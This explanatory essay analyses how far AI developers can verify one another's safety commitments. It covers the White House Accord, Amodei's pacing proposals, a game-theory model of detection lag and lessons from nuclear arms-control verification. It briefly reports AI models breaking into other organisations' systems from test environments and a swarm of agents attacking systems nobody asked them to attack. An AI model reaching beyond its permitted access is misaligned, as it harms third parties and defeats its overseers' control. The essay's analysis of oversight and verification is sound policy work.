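# Which Provisions of Safety Agreements Between AI Developers Rivals Can Check

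## What AI developers promise each other and what checking means

Safety agreements between AI developers are promises that competing companies make, to one another or to the public, about how they will train, test, release and guard their most capable models. Some already exist as voluntary pledges, and company leaders and researchers have proposed others. A developer that slows down, or that moves staff and computers from building better models to making them safe, gives an advantage to any competitor that does not. It might accept this if it could see its competitors doing the same. How much it can see depends on the promise, since a public release is visible to everyone but a company can train a model for months without telling anybody.

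In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a six-week delay to the company's next model "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic took that delay alone. A year's slowdown would far exceed the usual lead, and for that the company has set a condition, stating in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also said that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, which Cold War treaties counted.

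Anthropic was worried about AI that speeds up AI development. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic said it would spend the following months bringing governments, researchers and rival developers together to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that sceptics can read such pronouncements as business strategy, a way to draw regulators to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing toward it. The statement alone does little to answer them, because it commits Anthropic to nothing until somebody can verify that the others have paused.

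### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of learned numbers, called its weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

A training run is the computation that produces the weights. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Rounds of reinforcement learning follow, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Compute is the computing work used to train the model and later to run it. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication.

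Release means making a model available outside the company, as an online service or by publishing the weights. Internal deployment means using the model inside the company that built it, before or without a release. Rivals have reason to care about internal deployment because a model that is never released can still help build its successor. When Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

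Each provision of an agreement is a separate promise. A provision is detectable if a breach is likely to leave signs that an outsider would notice. It is verifiable if an outsider can have good reason to be confident that the company is keeping it. Verifiability is the higher standard, because the absence of signs of a breach is often not good evidence that the company is complying.

Rivals can to some degree detect breaches of one promise in the White House Accord of September 2026, but they can barely verify that a developer is keeping it. The signatories promised to keep their models from breaking into computer systems that nobody meant them to enter. The victim of a breach may find the intrusion, and companies sometimes report incidents themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases reported by Anthropic in which Claude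 models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, as well as testing incidents disclosed by Meta and OpenAI. But a developer with no reported incidents may have sound controls or may have missed what its models did, and a rival cannot tell which from outside.

False alarms, in which a complying party appears to be in breach, also matter. For example, a developer that rents more chips to serve its customers can look from the outside much like one preparing a training run it has promised not to start.

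### Joint promises from 2023 to the White House Accord

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, securing model weights and sharing information. Eight more joined that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including those four, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, but the promise not to develop or deploy was much harder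 to check because the same company chose the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results.

The most recent joint text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the accord's name is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

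They agreed on four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (roughly, whether a model pursues what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the models themselves.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
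3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase from the Accord's text that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

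None of these layers caps compute, limits the size of a training run or fixes the date of a release. The Accord concerns how a company supervises itself, and no layer requires the company to send its reports to other signatories as well as to its own board. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They can compare methods at these meetings, but the agreement to meet does not entitle them to see one another's results. Trump called the Accord morally binding, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

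The September text had no dates. The companies later agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the list, which names SpaceX where reports of the signing named xAI. The commitments differ considerably in what they would let outsiders see.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could see |
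|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company's word, perhaps some names and job titles |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | An announcement, which the auditor can confirm |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
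| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | Nothing, unless the company discloses the meeting |

Apart from the roadmap, the hiring of an auditor is the easiest item to confirm from outside, but it is only a visible proxy for what people care about. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a rival could know on 1 January that all six companies have auditors and still not know whether any company's controls work. The wording on board committees is weaker still, because a company that only promised to "aim" to hold a meeting has not clearly broken its promise if the meeting never happens.

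### Amodei's proposals for pacing the frontier

Two essays by Amodei go further than the Accord by addressing the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on risk can keep up, because AI had begun to accelerate its own development since roughly the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take in strict order.

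The first step is to embed evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei calls this the "key step" for making any promise about pace verifiable and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

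Coordination among developers in democratic countries comes next, covering common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Antitrust law restricts how far rivals can coordinate on their own. Competitors may break the law if they agree to hold back output, or if they exchange confidential product and capacity plans that help them do so. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, while Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety.

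The remaining step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. ABC News reports that Amodei ranks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible agreement. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, is harder in his ranking, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself is harder still. This ranking reflects what governments might sign rather than what they could check. A state that broke a ban by using AI in a secret weapons programme would probably leave much less evidence than a test at a shared standards body, which would produce a record both sides could read.

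The sequel appeared on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns from voluntary steps to legislation and offers five principles for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them, and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Risk assessments each time a developer starts to train a frontier model or to use it internally, with disclosure of serious incidents.
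2. Mandatory testing by government or by licensed third parties, who could block both releases and internal training.
3. Embedded evaluators with employee-like access.
4. A speed limit: a waiting period before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security.

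Under such a law, a developer could rely on an inspector to check its rivals instead of watching them itself. The remaining question would be how far it could trust the inspector. No such law exists yet. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled, though its prospects may improve when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

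Anthropic has taken steps toward the five principles. It put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that catch attempts at misuse. It is moving more than 100 staff to alignment, security and safeguards work, in addition to the dozens who moved earlier. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh notes that this wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law, and that Amodei describes all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A rival that saw one of them lapse could not be sure whether Anthropic had broken a commitment or changed its policy.

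People also use "pacing" to mean different things, which take different evidence to check. Amodei means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He does not mean halting training. Checking a promise of this kind requires somebody to judge whether the time was adequate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in one country, or across the world, build AIs above a chosen level of capability. To check that, somebody has to know how capable a developer's models are before it releases them.

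Amodei also relies on a looser kind of observation. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company push others to copy them, and he asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other company a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits. Either way, rivals learn only about Anthropic's reputation, which is weak evidence of what Anthropic does.

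### Clauses that already depend on watching rivals

For some years, developers' safety frameworks have included provisions that depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, which allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures.

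The two triggers require quite different knowledge. A release is public, and OpenAI could buy access to the rival's product and try to get dangerous help from it. To know that a rival is about to pass a threshold, Anthropic would have needed information about a model still in training and safeguards that the rival had perhaps not yet built. Researchers have proposed similar clauses for promises about speed. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a developer work out how fast it can safely advance and commit to going no faster, except where keeping the promise would make it fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Someone would still have to provide evidence that the competitor is less cautious.

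These clauses make mistakes more harmful because a false alarm can lead both developers to weaken their safeguards. If one wrongly concludes that its rival has dropped its safeguards, it may weaken its own. The rival, which is also watching, then has a real reason to do the same.

### Kinds of provision and classes of checking

The promises made or proposed so far cover a fairly small number of subjects. Some would cap the compute a company owns or uses, or limit the size of its training runs and the ability of the resulting models. Some govern the timing of public releases and internal deployment. Others set evaluation thresholds, which are test results at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. There are also provisions on the safeguards that stop users from getting dangerous help from a model, the security of the weights, the number of staff who work on safety, and the research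 a company agrees to pursue or avoid. Finally, some provisions let outside evaluators and auditors work inside the company.

Each of these promises may fall into one of three classes. Anyone can check some publicly, without the company's help. Outsiders can check others only through people or instruments in the company's offices and data centres. They cannot check the rest with any confidence. Measures that a company announces together can belong to different classes. For example, anyone can see whether Anthropic is keeping to its pause on general releases. Its 14-day wait is harder to check, because safety and security staff may use the new model during those two weeks, and an observer who saw the model running would still have to find out what the work was for.

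## How quickly a breach must be seen for a promise to enforce itself

No court or referee enforces most of these promises. A promise is self-enforcing if developers keep it anyway because a rival would notice a breach and respond soon enough to make it unprofitable. How soon the rival must notice and respond depends on what a developer gains by breaching, what it loses once the rival responds, and how much it cares about the future. A small model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, can be used to calculate this time limit in months.

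### The compliance condition

Suppose that two developers, A and B, promise each other to limit the pace of their work. Each month that both comply, each earns a payoff c, a single number for everything it cares about, such as revenue, its position against its rival and its safety from accidents. While A is in breach and B has not noticed, A earns d a month, which is more than c. Assume that B stops complying as soon as it notices, and that each then earns p a month, which is less than c. The detection lag L is the number of months between the start of the breach and the moment B notices it. If B needs time to restart its own work, that time also counts toward L.

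Developers also care less about later payoffs than present ones. The weight a developer puts on next month's payoff compared with this month's is δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. It is low for a developer that is impatient or expects somebody to win the race soon.

Complying forever is worth c + δc + δ²c + …, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Breaching brings d for L months and p in every month after that, which adds up to [d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L]/(1 − δ). A complies if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives c ≥ d − δ^L(d − p), and rearranging gives the compliance condition:

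δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

The right side compares the monthly gain from breaching with the monthly loss once the response comes. The left side is the weight A puts today on a loss that starts L months from now, so it shrinks as the lag grows.

For example, let c = 3, d = 4, p = 1 and δ = 0.9. The right side is then 1/3. Since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35 and to the eleventh about 0.31, A complies only if the lag is at most ten months. Complying is worth 30. A breach that B discovers after one month is worth 13, but one that stays hidden for eleven months is worth 30.6. The numbers are invented, and the table shows how much the answer depends on them.

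| Change to the example | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| Breaching pays 6 a month instead of 4 | 4 months |
| Breaching pays 10 a month | 2 months |
| Next month counts for 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 4 months |
| After the response, the breacher still earns 2 a month instead of 1 | 6 months |
| After the response, the breacher earns an extra 0.2 a month for every month it went unseen | 5 months |

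The condition is a special case of a more general result. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) covers players who learn of each other's actions late, but never more than K periods late. Its proof splits the game into K + 1 interleaved sequences of rounds. In each sequence, players respond only to earlier rounds of the same sequence, which everyone has seen by then. Each sequence therefore works like a game with no delay in which players discount the next round by a factor of δ^(K+1). Delay has the same effect as impatience, and sufficiently patient players can still cooperate. The proof requires a known upper limit on the delay. If news of a breach might take any length of time, or never come, cooperation requires further assumptions about how accurate the news is.

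### Leads that a response cannot take back

The last two rows of the table are probably closest to AI development, because a developer that secretly trains a better model still has the model, and what it learned by building it, after its rival responds. Anthropic wrote, in discussing a joint pause, that whoever continues while others stop "could inherit the lead". In the last row, a developer whose breach goes unseen for ten months earns 3 a month after the response, as much as it earned by complying, so the response is no longer a penalty.

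*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of lead between two AI firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. In one version, each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that goes at full speed during the lag builds a lead equal to the lag multiplied by the difference between full speed and the safe pace. The rival can then race too, which stops the lead from growing but does not close it.

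Detection speed matters most when racing is moderately dangerous compared with what a firm gains by it. In that case, the firms can keep to the safe pace only if the lag before a breach is seen is below a certain length. When the danger is low, no lag is short enough. When the danger is high, the firms can keep to the safe pace whatever the lag, because neither gains by racing, even in secret.

The tolerable lag in detecting a breach may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret programme that starts later can go faster. In Gan's example, where compute doubles every six months, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it began cheating at the start, 8.6 months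 if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. A check that takes ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even if both sides had complied until then.

Gan found that the window is even shorter between near equals. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The leading US companies, which are only a few months apart, probably resemble this case more than the main example. But these figures are illustrative, and the short windows are a problem only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a leader that never noticed the breach and restarted on schedule would still reach the final milestone first.

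*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers agreements between states, argues that leaving both sides able to resume work immediately discourages breaches. Either side could break such an agreement overnight, but the side that detects the breach could also resume immediately, so the breacher would have less time to get ahead and less reason to try.

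### Uncertain detection and false alarms

So far B has always discovered the breach after exactly L months, but in practice B might discover it early, late or never. Suppose B has the same chance of noticing in each month of the breach. With the numbers of the first example, a chance of about 6% a month is enough to make A comply, although B would then take 18 months on average to notice. This average is longer than the ten-month limit because discovery a given number of months early hurts A more than discovery the same number of months late helps it.

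Gan reached a similar conclusion with different payoffs, finding that a 32% chance of detection before the follower catches up would be enough to deter it. But 68% of attempted breaches would still succeed. By Gan's formula, holding that figure to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. Deterring a rival that calculates as the model assumes therefore takes much less monitoring than protecting against one that does not.

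False alarms are harder to deal with. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is in breach, and B's monitoring raises an alarm in 80% of cases with a breach and 10% of cases without one. Out of 1,000 such cases, the 100 with a breach produce 80 alarms and the 900 without one produce 90. So only 80 of the 170 alarms, or about 47%, are real.

Even if B caught every breach, the chance that an alarm reflects a real one would rise only to 53%, whereas cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% would raise it to 90%. The absence of an alarm is more informative because it lowers the chance of a breach from 10% to 2.4%. This holds only if B usually catches breaches. If B caught 20% of them, the chance would fall only to 9%.

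B then has to decide how to respond to an alarm that is slightly more likely to be false than true. If B checks every month and ends the agreement permanently at the first alarm, an agreement with an honest A will last ten months on average, which lowers the value of complying from 30 to about 20.5. But if B waits until it is certain, A can breach at little risk.

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, groups of companies that agree to limit output and keep prices high. Each member sees the market price, which falls both when another member secretly sells more and when customers happen to buy less. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, examined how such a cartel could police itself. In models of this kind, the members compete freely for a limited time whenever the price falls below a set level, and then cooperate again. Every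 member can work out that nobody cheats in the resulting equilibrium, but they still have to respond to low prices because cheating would otherwise go unpunished.

Two AI developers could do the same by responding to each alarm for a fixed time. With the payoffs and error rates above, three months of racing after each alarm keeps the value of complying at about 26 and still makes breaching unprofitable. Neither side has to treat an alarm as proof of bad faith, so some trust survives. The developers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an alarm and when the response ends. A temporary response also works poorly against a breach that gives a lasting lead, because the breacher is still ahead when cooperation resumes.

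B could also wait for a second alarm. Two independent alarms would raise the probability that a breach has occurred to 88%. But waiting lengthens the lag, and the alarms may not be independent. For instance, the same growth in ordinary business may lead to both a large chip order and a new data centre.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only two developers, but six companies signed the White House Accord. If a developer watches five honest rivals, and each has an independent 10% chance of triggering a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is 41%. If the developer responds to one alarm by racing, it also harms the four rivals that did not trigger it. Developers may also be more tempted to breach when there are more of them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that each company races harder as the number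 of companies grows, because each considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates for everyone.

The model also treats a breach as all or nothing. A developer might instead exceed a limit by a few per cent, which would gain it less but be harder to distinguish from measurement error.

Developers may comply for reasons other than fear of a response, such as the law, employees who would object, or their own fear of an accident. If racing is so dangerous that d is no larger than c, the compliance condition holds at any lag. Checking can matter even then because, according to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, firms that face a high risk of disaster would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

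### Four properties for grading a provision

The model suggests four things to ask about any provision.

1. Visibility of the trace is whether a breach leaves a sign that a rival could notice, and whether the rival needs access to the company to see it. If there is no sign, fear of a response gives nobody a reason to comply.
2. Detection lag is how long the sign takes to reach the rival. Release dates have the shortest lag, since a public launch is visible the same day. Arms-control treaties likewise ask whether detection is timely enough to allow a response. The tolerable lag is shorter when a breach pays more, and it may shrink as compute grows.
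3. Size of error covers both missed breaches and false alarms. For a limit on a quantity, it also covers how far an estimate may be from the truth. If a rival can estimate a competitor's compute only to within a factor of two, it cannot reliably detect a developer that exceeds its cap by 20%.
4. Whether the breach can be undone depends on what the breacher keeps after the response. A company that misses a deadline for a safety report can still publish it. A company that trains a forbidden model can delete the weights, but its researchers still know how they built it. A rival needs an earlier and more reliable sign of the forbidden model than of the missing report.

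## Three levels of checking in arms control, applied to AI companies

The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other to keep their arms control promises, so they spent much of the Cold War trying to check them. They monitored each other from a distance, agreed on measures that made monitoring easier, and eventually let inspectors in. AI companies can do some version of all three, but they have weaker tools and fewer rights than states.

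### Satellites, declarations and inspectors

Remote observation needs no help from the other side. A state uses its own tools, which treaties call national technical means, such as satellites, radar that tracks missile tests, and sensors that detect distant explosions. The SALT I agreements of 1972 formally relied on these tools alone. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the Soviets rejected inspections because they feared espionage. The two sides therefore limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. On land these were mostly concrete silos, which took a long time to build and could not move. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the later success to better satellites.

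Each side feared the other's nuclear warheads, and launchers were only a proxy for them. SALT I did not limit warheads, so both countries could fit several to each missile, and the number of warheads grew while the launchers stayed within the limits. The 2010 New START treaty let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles. An AI agreement that caps chips because they are easy to count would have the same weakness as SALT I, since a developer could stay within the cap and learn to train better models with the same number of chips.

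Cooperative measures make remote observation more informative. Under several later treaties, each side declared where its missiles and bombers were and gave notice when it destroyed any. Some treaties required a state to open the roofs above its weapons so that satellites could see them. Others banned jamming the satellites or covering mobile missiles with nets.

Even false declarations are useful, because they give rivals claims to check, and detailed claims are easier to disprove. A rival may need to visit only one base to disprove a state's count of the missiles there, but would have to know about most of the state's bases to disprove a reported total. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.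 Likewise, a developer that declares the compute, date and site of each run gives rivals much more to check than one that declares only a yearly total.

On-site inspection became necessary when the weapons were too small and mobile for satellites to follow. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, many of which travelled on vehicles that could move at night. Besides inspecting declared sites, each side stationed up to 30 monitors at one of the other's missile factories. The monitors stayed outside, watching the perimeter and checking any vehicle leaving through the gates that was large enough to carry a banned missile. They measured its load or, if necessary, X-rayed it.

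Inspectors can miss whatever lies outside the places they are allowed to visit. Before the 1990s, the IAEA mainly checked nuclear sites that states had declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret facilities, some of them next to buildings inspectors were visiting, and outsiders discovered this only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then negotiated wider rights of access, which many states have accepted. An AI agreement would face the same problem if inspectors could enter only the data centres a company had listed.

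The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a breach but learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, more than a decade after the treaty took effect. Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

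### The Threshold Test Ban

SALT I required each side to count objects it could see. A limit on the size of something out of sight is harder to check, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty showed. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

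The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with verification, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). The US arms-control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised it to 150 because the defence secretary insisted. The limit took effect only in 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger weapons first. It also tolerated one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, under what officials called the "whoops" clause.

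American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves they produced. They measured the strength of the waves at stations around the world, averaged the results into a magnitude M, and worked out the yield q in kilotons from a formula:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

A and B came from explosions of known yield, mostly American ones in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. But hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits them well. The same bomb therefore produced a stronger signal in Kazakhstan, and the formula overestimated its yield unless analysts corrected for the difference. Analysts had known of this problem since the 1960s. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965.

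Officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Part of this error was random and differed from test to test. The rest was systematic, because a wrong bias correction would push every estimate for a test site in the same direction.

As soon as the 150-kiloton limit took effect, the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets denied exceeding the limit. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction, but they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested because they did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. This led to more false alarms, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely"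 violations.

Scientists disputed the charge. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed it to a failure to account properly for the geology. Van der Vink and Paine found that some Soviet tests appeared to exceed 150 kilotons even with the best correction, but no more than random error would explain. Critics of the treaty were not persuaded. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that after the United States lowered its estimates, the Soviets nearly doubled the size of their tests within a year and again appeared to violate the treaty.

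Van der Vink and Paine favoured further limits on testing, so they were not neutral. Stronger evidence comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), which drew on classified estimates. After 14 years of US observation, the committee could rule out any major Soviet violation, but it could not tell whether the Soviets had complied fully or had slightly exceeded the limit a few times.

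President Reagan wanted to measure yields on site. American technicians would lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, where the shock wave would crush it, and calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortened. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a test at the other's site. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August. The cable method put the American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while the Soviets reported 140 kilotons from distant seismic measurements, a method American officials had called unreliable. An American ambassador said the test was clearly below the limit. The two sides then agreed on inspections for tests above 35 kilotons and on-site measurements for those above 50, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

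### Caps that rivals estimate from a distance

The same difficulty arises with any numerical cap that a rival estimates from outside, such as a limit on compute. Suppose the cap is 100 units and a rival's estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, in the sense used for the Soviet tests. If an honest developer is exactly at the cap, half of the estimates will be above it. To keep false alarms to 2.5%, the rival has to ignore every estimate below 200. If its estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.3, it could raise the alarm at 130. The table shows how likely a single estimate is to reveal a breach at each threshold.

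| True size (cap = 100) | Error factor 2, alarm at 200 | Error factor 1.3, alarm at 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 7% | 27% |
| 150 | 21% | 86% |
| 200 | 50% | more than 99% |
| 300 | 87% | more than 99% |

Better measurement is therefore very valuable, and combining methods is one way to get it. By van der Vink and Paine's formula, two independent methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two are accurate to within a factor of 1.6 when combined, and three are accurate to within a factor of 1.5. But combining methods reduces only random error. If a rival is wrong about how efficiently a developer uses its chips, all estimates that rely on that assumption will be wrong in the same direction, as estimates made with the Nevada formula were.

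Calibration corrects systematic error by comparing estimates with cases where the true answer is known. The Threshold Test Ban required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, but this was due only on ratification, and the two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988. Before a cap takes effect, developers could disclose the compute they used for a few past training runs and agree on the estimation method. They would still have to trust each other's figures, and the calibration would go out of date as training methods changed.

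Even when rivals' measurements have a wide margin of error, a developer that exceeds the cap by that margin still risks detection. American officials told Congress that a Soviet test that appeared to be 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 or less. A state that tested at 200 kilotons could not know whether its rival would measure 150 or 250.

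The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted the factor of two because they expected to notice repeated violations and thought the Soviets would gain little from a single hidden one. This reasoning is weaker for AI because a single forbidden training run may give a developer a lasting lead, and rivals would have only that run to measure.

### Adequate verification

Arms-control negotiators call verification "adequate" if a state can detect a significant breach in time to respond. They have rarely demanded certainty. The time available depends on the factors in the compliance condition, and whether a breach is significant depends on what the violator would gain from it.

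The Senate committee applied this kind of standard to the Threshold Test Ban. It asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff how large a Soviet evasion would have to be to matter militarily. It concluded that the Soviets could test slightly above 150 kilotons without the United States being certain, but that a significant evasion would be slow, costly and risky. For example, the Soviets might disguise a 300-kiloton explosion as one of about 35 kilotons by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Digging the cavity would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the United States might notice the work. The committee judged the treaty's monitoring sufficient.

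The IAEA has turned the idea into a timetable. Its inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material at a site into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of enough to make one bomb. The IAEA sets this amount at eight kilograms for plutonium, though some critics think a state could build a bomb with much less. Critics also say that modern equipment enriches uranium too fast for the old timetable, a problem that would probably be worse in AI.

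How much verification is adequate is partly a political choice. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, explained that people who disagree about a treaty's benefits will also disagree about how much verification it needs. It argued that even a ban on all nuclear tests could be adequately verifiable if the benefits outweighed the harm from tests too small to detect. AI developers have not agreed how much extra compute, or how many months of hidden work, would count as a significant breach, so nobody can yet say whether a method of checking is good enough.

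### The trade-off between transparency and security

Better verification usually requires a state to reveal more, and some of what it reveals may help its rival. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state could secretly arm and its rival monitors it. The first state must be open enough for the rival to detect cheating, or the rival will not agree to a deal. But if it is too open, the rival may learn enough about its weaknesses to gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions.

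Negotiations between the world wars fit this account. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies and newspapers could easily count. They failed to agree on limits to armies and air forces, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Inspections might have solved this problem, but Britain feared they would reveal how few military supplies it had.

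By the late 1990s Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, yet it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that protected Saddam Hussein. Both sides had good reason for their positions on that office, since it was also responsible for hiding weapons programmes, and the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

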